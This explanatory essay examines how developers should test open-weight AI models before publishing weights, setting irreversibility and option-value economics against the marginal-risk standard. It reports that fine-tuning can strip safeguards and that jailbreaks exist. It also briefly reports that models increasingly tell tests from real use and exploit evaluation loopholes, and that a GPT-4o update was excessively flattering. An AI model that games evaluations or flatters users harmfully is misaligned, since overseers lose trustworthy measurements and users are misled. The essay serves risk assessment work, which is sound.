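# Irreversibility and marginal risk as standards for testing open-weight AI models before release

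## What must a developer decide before publishing a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are examples. A developer cannot take back such a model after publishing it, because the copies are on machines that the developer does not control and mostly does not know about.

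Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how the inability to recall published weights should affect testing before release. Some argue that a model that can't be recalled needs harder tests and a wider safety margin than one its developer can switch off. Others would judge the release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with existing models, tools and information. Both positions depend on what a developer gives up by publishing the weights and how much tests can reveal beforehand.

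### What weights are, and what others can do with them

A model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers that a comparatively short program combines with a user's text to compute a reply. A large language model has billions of them. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the replies, so the weights contain whatever the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Someone who downloads the weights pays none of that and needs only the hardware to run them.

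Developers choose how much access to give to a model. A company can keep a model entirely in-house, but more often it hosts the model, keeping the weights on servers it controls while users send requests through an app or from their own software through a programming interface (API). Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. Publishing the weights gives more access, and releasing the training data and code as well gives more still. Most models called "open source" are released without the training data and code, and some carry restrictive licences, which is why Bengio and colleagues prefer the term "open-weight".

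Developers have good reasons to publish a model's weights. Outside researchers can examine the model itself, not just its answers, and sometimes find flaws that the developer missed. A clinic can adapt a model for note-taking while keeping patients' data on its own machines. Groups that cannot afford to train a large model can tune an existing one for a minority language.

The freedom to run and modify a model's weights also allows harmful uses. Hosted models usually run behind filters, separate programs that check requests and replies and block dangerous ones. A person running the weights at home can leave the filters out. The model's learned habit of refusing certain requests is a little harder to remove, but further training can undo it. Some developers use training methods meant to resist such tampering, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight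 AI systems* reports that a few dozen training examples can defeat the current methods within minutes. According to the institute's own research, removing dangerous material from the training data works much better, because an attacker then has to teach the model something it never learned.

People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, according to a count in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Anyone can then upload the altered version for others, often in another country, who may alter it again.

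Users can also build a model into a larger system by adding a harness (or scaffold), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentFlow, a program that improves harnesses automatically. Using an open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in a production web browser, and the vendor confirmed all of them. The work took a cluster of 192 graphics processors seven days, which is more computing power than a hobbyist is likely to have, but the people running it didn't need anyone's permission to use the model.

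### What a developer can still do after a bad discovery

If an outside researcher shows, a month after launch, that a model can help with something dangerous and the developer's own tests missed it, the developer's options depend almost entirely on where the weights are. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) treats the public download as the point where the developer loses operational control. The comparison below combines Zhang's account with those of Casper and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues, and the UK AI Security Institute.

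| Control | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filter requests and replies | The developer tightens the filters for every user at once | The developer can offer a better filter; anyone can run the model without it |
| Correct the model | The developer installs a patched version or returns to an earlier one | The developer can publish a corrected version; users may keep the old one |
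| Watch for misuse | The developer monitors traffic and keeps records | Nobody has a central view; researchers look for traces such as modified copies |
| Exclude a user | The developer checks identities and closes accounts | The developer cannot cut off a person who holds a copy |
| Withdraw the model | The developer shuts down the service | Hosting platforms can delete the files, which slows the spread but leaves existing copies working |

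Two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate the last row. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting platform Hugging Face, according to Casper and colleagues.

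A more abrupt withdrawal followed in June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on June 12, and the company was disabling both models for all customers in order to comply. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken. It understood the concern to be a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) that exposed only minor software flaws, and it argued that other public models could find the same flaws. According to Riegler and colleagues, the government lifted the directive on June 30, after its own researchers had tested the safeguards. Whoever was right, the government could stop access to the models, examine the evidence and restore access in under three weeks.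 If the models' weights had been published, every downloaded copy would have kept running despite the order.

Developers have more control over hosted models than over published weights, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Shutting down a hosted model prevents future requests, but it doesn't undo help the model has already given, and someone must first notice the problem. Users can also bypass a hosted model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. Thieves could copy closed weights too, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Developers also keep some influence over open models. Removing a model from the main platforms makes it considerably harder for casual users to get, and publishing a safer replacement can make an unsafe model obsolete sooner. But a developer cannot stop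 a determined person who already has the file from using it.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Because a developer has fewer remedies after publishing a model's weights, testing beforehand matters more. Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do through prompting, tools or further training. A model that fails a hard programming problem on a single attempt without tools may solve it if it can run its code, read the error messages and try again, or if testers first train it on similar problems.

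A model's test score depends on the testing set-up as well as the model, and the set-up can make a large difference. Riegler and colleagues report that on a benchmark of 89 computer-terminal tasks, a single model's pass rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the harness around it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a similar result from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found in 2024 that on certain multi-step tasks, the elicitation method mattered much more than the model version.

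A little notation shows what follows. Let $M$ be the set of elicitation methods that the testers tried, and let $s(m)$ be the model's score under method $m$. The best result they can report is

$$S_{\text{test}} = \max_{m \in M} s(m).$$

Once the weights are public, other people can try everything in $M$ and more besides. Call their larger set $M'$. Since $M'$ contains $M$,

$$S_{\text{later}} = \max_{m \in M'} s(m) \;\geq\; S_{\text{test}}.$$

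The difference $S_{\text{later}} - S_{\text{test}}$ is the elicitation gap. If testers get a model to solve 40 tasks out of 100, they have shown that it can solve at least 40, but it may be able to solve 60. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can establish that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

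Hosted models also have an elicitation gap, since their users invent new prompts and build new harnesses. But the host decides whether to allow fine-tuning and can see some of what people try. With published weights, $M'$ includes every modification anyone can afford, and it keeps growing as techniques improve. Testers can anticipate some of these modifications through malicious fine-tuning, in which they train the model further as an attacker would.

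The inequality applies only to the best performance that anyone obtains on a given test. Most people who download a model will do worse than a skilled evaluation team. The score may also be a poor guide to usefulness in the world, because the model may have seen the questions during training or the test may leave out the hard parts of a real task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause catastrophe, points out that weak tests can overstate practical ability as well as miss it, and that uncertainty about a model does not prove that it has a hidden dangerous capability. However, Bengio and colleagues note that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

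### Effort, margin and release

A developer must decide how hard testers should try to elicit the model's capabilities, how much safety margin to require, and whether to release the weights. Arguments about open weights often treat these three decisions as one. The safety margin is the required gap between the capability testers measure and the level the developer judges dangerous.

"Stricter testing" can mean trying harder to elicit a model's capabilities or setting a wider safety margin. Suppose, as an invented example, that experts regard a model as dangerous if it can solve 70 of 100 test tasks. The model solves 40 with plain prompting and 55 with tools and fine-tuning. With a margin of 10 tasks, the limit is 60 and the model passes on either measurement. With a margin of 20, the limit is 50, so the model passes after the easier test and fails after the harder one. More elicitation takes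 experts, computing power and time, but it yields information about the model. A wider margin takes no resources to adopt, but it yields no information and may hold back a harmless model. The two are partial substitutes, because a developer that has tried most of what an attacker would try leaves less for the margin to cover.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) treats these choices separately. On elicitation, developers that sign must at least match the abilities of the people who might plausibly misuse the model. A list of techniques is not enough to show that a developer has met this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gave one policy 50% on a comparable criterion. The policy listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use, but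 did not explain why these would match the efforts of an actual attacker.

The Code requires the safety margin to allow for evaluations that did not reveal the model's full capabilities, capability gains after the assessment, and safeguards that somebody later disables. The developer may then proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not, its options include keeping the model off the market, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it.

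A developer can also release a model in stages. It might offer the model to vetted users first, then to the public as a hosted service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use. Two developers with the same test results and margins could still choose differently, for instance because one places more value on outside research.

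### The two standards

The irreversibility standard treats publishing a model's weights as a decision that a developer cannot undo. A developer that underestimates a hosted model can later correct part of the mistake, but it cannot recall published weights. Supporters conclude that, before publishing, the developer should try harder to elicit the model's capabilities and keep a wider safety margin. Waiting also has option value, the expected gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. The standard allows developers to publish weights, but calls for stronger evidence before they do.

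Under the marginal-risk standard, a developer assesses how much risk a release would add to what already exists. If people can already get the same help from a search engine, a rival's hosted model or other published weights, withholding one more model prevents little harm and sacrifices the benefits of openness. Supporters therefore want the developer to specify a baseline of existing models, tools and information, and to test the new model against it. A capability that looks alarming in isolation may add almost no risk if existing tools already provide it, but a great deal if they don't.

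So the irreversibility standard mainly concerns how certain a developer should be, while the marginal-risk standard concerns what it should be certain about. Write $\Delta R$ for the risk that a release adds to the baseline, $L$ for the most added risk that the developer will accept, and $\delta$ for the chance of error it will tolerate. A rule that combines the two would be

$$\Pr(\Delta R > L) \leq \delta,$$

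with a smaller $\delta$ for published weights than for a hosted model. The marginal-risk standard supplies $\Delta R$, and irreversibility bears on $\delta$.

Existing documents mix the two in this way. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing an open-weight model with existing tools and closed models, and reserves the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models. The Code lets a developer do less for a new model that is no riskier than a suitable reference model, if the comparison itself has a wide enough safety margin. This reference model differs slightly from a marginal-risk baseline because the developer must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, while a baseline can include dangerous tools that people already have.

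## What does the marginal-risk standard ask, and why did it gain support?

The marginal-risk standard calls for comparing what happens if a developer publishes a model's weights with what happens if it doesn't. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for this comparison. It adapts threat modelling, a computer-security practice in which analysts work out who might attack a system, by what route, and what defences already exist. The paper's 25 authors included academics, civil-society researchers, and employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models.

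The paper argued that without such a procedure, researchers could look at the same facts and reach opposite conclusions. If an open-weight model gave accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, one researcher could see clear evidence of danger, while another could point out that the same information was already on the internet.

### The six steps

An analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

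1. Threat identification: name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who would do it with what resources.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm happens without open-weight models.
3. Existing defences: find out what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law, and how well it works.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: show what open-weight models add, given those risks and defences.
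5. Ease of defence: estimate how far new or better defences could reduce the added risk.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the conclusion depends on, for example a forecast of how fast models will improve.

One of the paper's cases is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software. Those who might misuse it range from lone hackers to state-sponsored teams. Attackers had an advantage before language models existed, because they need only one working flaw while defenders must address them all. Attackers also already had tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it breaks, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing systems' defenses. Defenders layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, run detection tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report bugs.

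The authors knew of no case in which malicious users had automated vulnerability detection with an open-weight model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open-weight models. A hosted model would not necessarily have been safer, because looking for flaws in code is often legitimate and a host can't easily tell a criminal from a programmer checking their own work. When the authors showed ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 the code behind a recent vulnerability, both spotted the flaw.

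Defending against the added risk also looked feasible. Security teams were already building language models into their own tools, and they had better access than attackers to the systems they were protecting. The authors concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep getting the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not help attackers far more than defenders.

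Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to digitally altered intimate images made without the subject's consent, but here they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them using older techniques. But once someone had tuned an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, people with no expertise could use it. Hosted services could block such requests, but users of open weights could easily get around these blocks. Some of the models ran on a phone, so stopping their spread was not feasible, although platforms could still take down the images and the versions tuned to make them.

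### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They found that four of the seven offered no evidence of marginal risk. Gopal and colleagues, writing in 2023 about pandemic pathogens, did not compare an open-weight model's help with what people could find on the internet or get by jailbreaking a hosted model. Hazell's study of targeted phishing emails did not examine whether the emails would get past the protections in mail services and operating systems. Musser showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of running the fake accounts that spread it, which is probably larger.

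Only Thiel and colleagues' study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material passed every step. They estimated that photorealistic material of this kind made up less than 1% of the total on offenders' forums, and found that people had made most of it with the openly available Stable Diffusion models. They also examined where defences such as watermarks fell short.

These scores are one group's judgement of one study per topic, and Kapoor and colleagues did not choose the studies because they compared open models with anything else. They also stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. For example, Gopal and colleagues could be right that a model gives out dangerous information, even if they haven't shown that releasing the model makes an attack more likely.

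### Added harm as a difference

The six steps amount to estimating a difference between two quantities. Let $H_1$ be the harm that occurs if the developer publishes the weights, and $H_0$ the harm that occurs over the same period if it does not. The marginal risk is

$$\Delta R = \mathbb{E}[H_1] - \mathbb{E}[H_0],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Threat identification settles which harms count. Existing risk and existing defences go into the estimate of $\mathbb{E}[H_0]$. The evidence of marginal risk and the ease of defence then show how far $\mathbb{E}[H_1]$ differs from it.

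Suppose scammers in a city make 1,000 phishing attempts a year. Two per cent succeed, and each success costs the victim \$5,000, so victims lose \$100,000 in total. A new open-weight model helps the scammers make 1,500 attempts and succeed 3% of the time, which raises the total to \$225,000. The marginal risk is the increase of \$125,000. If email providers respond with better filters that they would not otherwise have built, and the success rate falls back to 2%, the total drops to \$150,000 and the marginal risk to \$50,000.

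In this example, the absolute risk is the full \$150,000. Supporters of the marginal-risk standard think this figure is misleading for release decisions because most of the harm would have happened anyway. Withholding the weights could prevent at most \$50,000 of it. If the model had changed nothing, the absolute risk would still be \$100,000, so a developer that looked only at that figure might withhold a model that adds no harm. Similarly, a test of absolute risk can count a model's help against it even when people already get the same help elsewhere.

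Absolute risk is still the right figure for some decisions. A city choosing how much to spend on fraud prevention should consider all \$150,000, whatever tools the scammers used. Marginal risk can also be negative, since defenders use open-weight models too and may gain more from a release than attackers do.

### How the standard reached governments

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the US Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of AI models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments in February 2024, the month Kapoor and colleagues finished their paper, and received 332. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published that July, based its analysis on marginal risk.

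NTIA reported that commenters generally agreed with this approach. *AI Model Weights*, the online version of the background chapter in NTIA's report, quotes Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and GitHub in favour. Some of these companies had an obvious interest in lighter rules for open models, but the supporters also included the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological threats. Some of the support came from people who had designed the framework, as Bommasani and other researchers also submitted a comment.

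NTIA's main reason was fairness between similar technologies. It wanted to avoid restrictions on open-weight models that were unduly stricter than those on other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It therefore counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions:

- It had to be greater with widely available weights than with closed ones.
- It had to be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from smaller AI models.
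- It had to go beyond the risk from weights that developers had already published.

The test is demanding because a risk does not count if any one of those three alternatives already creates it equally. The choice of alternatives for the baseline later became one of the main disputes about the standard.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor specific risks and not to restrict publication for the time being. For each risk, officials would choose leading indicators (early signs that the risk was growing), set a threshold for each indicator, and prepare possible responses. NTIA also wanted criteria for deciding which models to test before developers published the weights.

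One proposed indicator was the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. If open models reliably follow closed ones, officials can examine today's closed models to learn what people will soon be able to download. This matters because researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so, as NTIA recognized, its evidence might become strong enough to justify restricting a model only after the model was out.

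The standard gained international backing in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described a "high-level consensus" that had emerged since May 2024 in favour of judging greater openness by marginal risk, on the grounds that interventions should be proportionate to the risk that openness adds. The writing group included Kapoor and Bommasani, who had helped create the framework, and Elizabeth Seger, lead author of a 2023 paper on the dangers of open models that they had marked as incomplete. Her membership suggests that the consensus was more than the framework's creators endorsing their own work.

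The experts agreed on how to assess risk, but not on what the assessment would find. They noted that most research still did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models. Their agreement was also conditional on companies or regulators first setting a level of tolerable risk, since many small increases could otherwise add up to a large one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more reserved, presenting marginal risk as "one approach" to assessing open-weight models.

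### The 2024 findings and what came after

The standard spread while the available measurements were mostly reassuring. Early studies of chatbots from 2023 found that people obtained information relevant to biological weapons at similar rates whether they had only internet access or AI as well. In July 2024, NTIA said that no current model, open or closed, offered any uplift (added ability) over internet sources for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It added that information might not be the main obstacle, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill.

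NTIA called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear. Llama 2 might have helped attackers obtain employees' login credentials, but free attack tools were already common, and hackers might not bother to rebuild their methods around a language model. NTIA thought the largest near-term increase in risk might come from phishing and other ways of deceiving people.

These findings describe the models of 2023 and early 2024 and do not apply to later ones. In August 2025, OpenAI tested open and closed models on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting involved in biological work. According to Zhang, the best of them scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. This result makes it hard to keep assuming that models offer little beyond a web search, but it does not show how much an actual attacker would gain, because someone who can answer troubleshooting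 questions well may still lack a laboratory.

The low estimate for vulnerability detection is also dated, since AgentFlow used an open-weight model to find the browser flaws. The researchers who ran it reported the flaws to the vendor, so the case supports the prediction that defenders would benefit and is not an example of successful misuse. But Kapoor and colleagues assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, and that assumption now needs evidence.

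Marginal risk has not necessarily risen as fast as capability, because closed models have improved too, and people can now do more even if a particular developer withholds its weights. In the formula, $\mathbb{E}[H_0]$ has probably risen along with $\mathbb{E}[H_1]$. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. Casper and colleagues still regard the added risk of open weights, compared with closed models, as an unanswered question.

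### What testers have to do

Testing the new model alone cannot show how much risk its release adds. Testers also have to run the same tests on comparison models, as OpenAI did with several open and closed models before releasing gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company gave more weight to added harm than in earlier releases because it could not meaningfully intervene afterwards.

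Testers also have to put equal effort into every model they compare. Suppose a new model solves 55 of 100 tasks after fine-tuning, while an older public model solves 40 with plain prompts. The new model appears to solve 15 more tasks, but if the older model solves 53 after the same fine-tuning, the real difference is 2. A developer could make the opposite mistake by testing the older model thoroughly and barely testing its own, which would make a dangerous release look harmless.

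Let $S$ be a model's measured score and $g$ its elicitation gap, so that $S + g$ is the best score anyone could later get from it. The difference between a new model and a baseline model is then

$$(S_{\text{new}} + g_{\text{new}}) - (S_{\text{base}} + g_{\text{base}}) = (S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{base}}) + (g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{base}}).$$

If both scores are too low by the same amount, the measured difference between the models is still correct. This is an advantage of comparing models, but testers can't count on the errors being equal. A new model may respond better to fine-tuning than an old one, and outsiders have had less time to discover what it can do. So the measured difference may be too small or too large.

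Test scores are also only a proxy for harm, which is what the standard is about. An uplift study gets somewhat closer to measuring harm by giving some participants an AI model and others only existing resources, then comparing how well the two groups do. The result depends on which resources the second group has. If it has only the internet, the study measures what the model adds to the internet, and another open-weight model might add just as much.

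The standard can reduce the amount of testing as well as increase it. Suppose a new model solves 30 of the 100 tasks and an existing public model solves 60. Even if testers allow for an elicitation gap of 15 tasks, the new model reaches only 45, so the developer has good grounds for skipping an expensive investigation of that capability. This saving matters most to small groups publishing less capable models.

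However, the new model has to be weaker at the dangerous task itself, and general benchmarks may not show whether it is. NTIA noted that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, far fewer than a large language model. A small specialised model could score poorly on general tests and still add something new in biology. The comparison can also go out of date as people fine-tune the published model, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends explicit triggers for evaluating the difference. According to the framework, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

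### Is it a licence to release?

A developer could abuse the standard by pointing to a dangerous model someone else has published and declaring its own release harmless. NTIA rejected this reasoning, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that governments should manage the risks of open and closed models alike. Kapoor and colleagues' finding on intimate images also shows that their framework can count against open-weight models.

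The standard requires evidence from both sides. Someone who wants to stop a release has to show that it would add harm, and an alarming demonstration of what the model can do is not enough. A developer that claims its release would add no harm has to name the existing tools, test them, and show that they give the same help to the same people. A hosted model with the same knowledge is not an equivalent source if it reliably refuses to share it, but it may be if users can easily jailbreak it.

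A lack of evidence about marginal risk doesn't show that the risk is either large or small. Kapoor and colleagues found that for several kinds of misuse, the research was too weak to determine how large the marginal risk was. NTIA likewise declined to treat the lack of evidence for restrictions as proof that they would never be necessary.

In practice the burden has been less even, because developers can keep publishing weights while researchers gather evidence. NTIA recommended leaving that default in place. GitHub told the agency that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. That was a reasonable reading of the research in 2024, but the same argument would favour release even if nobody had studied the risk.

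Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their framework as a complete rule for release decisions. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks or for measuring what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and it does not cover unforeseen dangers. A developer could complete all six steps, find that $\Delta R$ could be anywhere from negligible to severe, and still not know whether to release the model.

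## Why would irreversibility justify stricter testing?

A developer may not know whether releasing a model's weights would add negligible or severe risk. It can publish them anyway or wait until it knows more. In the 1970s, economists studying environmental damage worked out when waiting is better. People who want stricter tests for open-weight models make much the same argument, usually without the mathematics.

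### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. The authorities could preserve the forest now and still log it later, but logging it would be irreversible. Arrow and Fisher argued that when nobody yet knows how much the forest will be worth, the authorities should mark down the expected benefits of logging to reflect the options it destroys. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the same idea that year.

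Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the model in its simplest form, with two periods. It carries over to weights as follows. Let $B_1$ be the net benefit in the first period and $B_2$ the net benefit in the second, with 1 in the brackets if the weights are public and 0 if they aren't. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the developer doesn't yet know, such as whether the model is dangerous. A developer that publishes in the first period is committed for both:

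$$V_{\text{publish}} = B_1(1) + \mathbb{E}[B_2(1,\theta)].$$

A developer that waits, and learns $\theta$ before the second period, can then pick whichever option turns out better:

$$V_{\text{wait and learn}} = B_1(0) + \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}\big].$$

If it waits but learns nothing, it has to choose on averages:

$$V_{\text{wait blind}} = B_1(0) + \max\big\{\mathbb{E}[B_2(0,\theta)],\, \mathbb{E}[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\}.$$

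Fisher's option value is the second quantity minus the third. It is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the facts can always make the choice they would have made without seeing them. This doesn't depend on disliking risk, so even a developer that cares only about the average outcome should give up something to keep the choice open.

Waiting can be the wrong choice even when its option value is positive. The developer has to weigh what it could learn by waiting against the first-period benefits it would lose by not publishing now.

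### An example with two periods

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Publishing its weights brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, and causes harm of 300 if the model is dangerous, whichever period the developer publishes in. If the developer publishes at the start without testing, the expected value is

$$10 + 10 - 0.05 \times 300 = 5.$$

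Suppose the developer instead waits one period, learns whether the model is dangerous, and publishes only if it is safe. It gives up the first period's benefit and has a 95% chance of getting the second:

$$0.95 \times 10 = 9.5.$$

Waiting is worth 4.5 more than publishing at once, even though the model is very probably safe and waiting halves the benefit of a safe model. This is because waiting removes a 5% chance of a harm of 300, which is an expected loss of 15. The two choices are equal when the chance of danger is about 3.4%. Below that, the delay loses more than it saves, and the developer should publish at once.

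Waiting is worthwhile here only because the developer learns something. If it learned nothing, it would expect a benefit of 10 and a harm of 15 from publishing in the second period, so it would never publish and would end up with 0. Knowledge is therefore worth 9.5 to a developer that has already decided to wait, while the decision to wait is worth 4.5 compared with publishing now. Economists have called both figures "option value". Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait from the net value of waiting. Fisher treats the two as equivalent, which they are only when waiting would be the better choice even without learning. A developer deciding whether to publish should use the net figure, 4.5.

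### What a test is worth

Waiting to learn whether a model is dangerous gives up the first period's benefits if the model turns out to be safe. A test can provide some of the same knowledge before that period begins, so those benefits aren't lost. A perfect and immediate test would raise the expected value to $0.95 \times 20 = 19$, because the developer would publish every safe model at once and never publish a dangerous one.

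Real tests miss things. Let $p$ be the chance that the model is dangerous, $s$ the chance that the test detects the danger if it is there, and $N$ the net loss the developer avoids by not releasing a dangerous model. Leaving false alarms aside for now, the test is worth

$$p \times s \times N.$$

Suppose the test detects 80% of dangerous models, so $p \times s = 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.04$. If the weights are public, a dangerous model does 300 units of harm and brings 20 units of benefit, so $N$ is 280 and the test is worth $0.04 \times 280 = 11.2$ units.

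Now suppose the developer hosts the same model, notices the danger during the first period, and withdraws the model after a tenth of the harm. By then the model has done 30 of harm and brought 10 of benefit, so $N$ is 20 and the same test is worth 0.8. The same test on the same model is worth 14 times as much before publishing weights because the developer cannot correct a mistake later.

Tests also raise false alarms. If the test wrongly flags 10% of safe models and the developer withholds them for good, each false alarm causes a loss of 20. The average loss is $0.95 \times 0.10 \times 20 = 1.9$.

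| | Published weights | Hosted model, withdrawn after one period |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the model is dangerous | 300 | 30 |
| Benefit if the model is dangerous | 20 | 10 |
| Net loss avoided by catching it | 280 | 20 |
| Value of detection | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Average cost of false alarms | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Value of acting on the test | 9.3 | −1.1 |

In the example, the developer should follow the test result before publishing weights but ignore it for the hosted model. Dangerous models are rare, so most alarms are false, and a flagged model has only about a 30% chance of being dangerous. That risk is still far too high for published weights, where releasing a flagged model has an expected value of about −69. Releasing a flagged model as a hosted service has an expected value of about 8, because the model is probably safe and the developer can shut it down if it isn't.

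More elicitation and a wider safety margin are also worth more when a developer is about to publish weights than when it will host the model. If more elicitation raises the detection rate from 80% to 90% without adding false alarms, it is worth 1.4 for published weights and 0.1 for the hosted model, so a developer can justify spending far more on testing before publishing.

A wider margin catches more dangerous models but also stops more safe ones. For published weights, the developer gains 0.14 from each extra percentage point of detection and loses 0.19 from each extra point of false alarms. Widening the margin therefore helps the developer if it catches at least 1.4 more points of dangerous models for each extra point of safe models it stops. For the hosted model, it would need to catch at least 19 more. With this test, a developer should heed an alarm before publishing weights if its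 initial estimate of the chance of danger was above 0.9%. For the hosted model, the threshold is 11%.

These contrasts depend heavily on assuming that the host catches the problem after a tenth of the harm is done. If a hosted model causes 200 of the 300 in harm before the developer notices, perhaps because a single user needed only one conversation, the net loss avoided is 190 and acting on the test is worth 5.7. A developer that would notice misuse late, or never, should therefore test a hosted model almost as strictly as an open-weight one.

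### Can the developer learn before it commits?

The argument for waiting depends on three conditions, which Fisher stated in a later paper on climate policy. The decision-maker must be uncertain about the costs and benefits, have a chance to learn more over time, and face at least one irreversible choice. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, also lists the chance to learn as a requirement separate from uncertainty and irreversibility.

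Delaying release is useful only if the developer learns something in the meantime. A developer that keeps its weights on a server for six months and studies nothing keeps the option to release later but gains nothing from the delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, where understanding improves as time passes, from learning by doing, where people find out about a technology by using it more widely. Waiting delays the technology's benefits, while wider use may spread a dangerous technology that nobody can withdraw.

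People learned much of what they know about open-weight models by using them. Thousands of outsiders try things that a test team did not think of. A developer cannot learn what they would find by keeping the model to itself, but it can learn part of it by hosting the model for them before releasing the weights. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) similarly argues that a company adopting AI can use a small trial to learn about its own needs while remaining free to commit later, but that the trial is useful only if what the company learns would affect the later decision.

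In the example, suppose the developer hosts the model for the first period, learns from use whether it is safe, and publishes it in the second period if it is. This is worth 18, compared with 9.5 for waiting without any release, but only if hosted use reveals the whole danger. Users behind filters who cannot fine-tune the model will not discover what an attacker could do with the weights, so the developer still has to test for that itself.

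Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also allows a harmful technology to become safer while society waits, for example if researchers develop a vaccine or officials write new rules. A developer might therefore have reason to hold back an AI model even if it already knew exactly what the AI could do.

### Is holding back reversible?

The example treats withholding as a choice the developer can undo at any time by uploading a file. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because no one can go back in time. If a government delays an oil project for five years, people can never get the oil when they would have had it. He adds that permanence alone doesn't call for caution, since some permanent losses, such as that of a wisdom tooth, aren't serious.

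Sunstein separates two meanings of irreversibility that people often confuse. In ordinary speech, a harm is irreversible if nobody can restore what was there before, which makes the harm more serious. In the economics of investment, a decision is irreversible if nobody can recover its costs, and its special disadvantage is that the decision-maker can no longer wait for information. Publishing weights is irreversible in both senses. The first sense explains why the harm in the example is 300 for published weights and only 30 for a hosted model. The second explains why a developer might wait even before it has a test.

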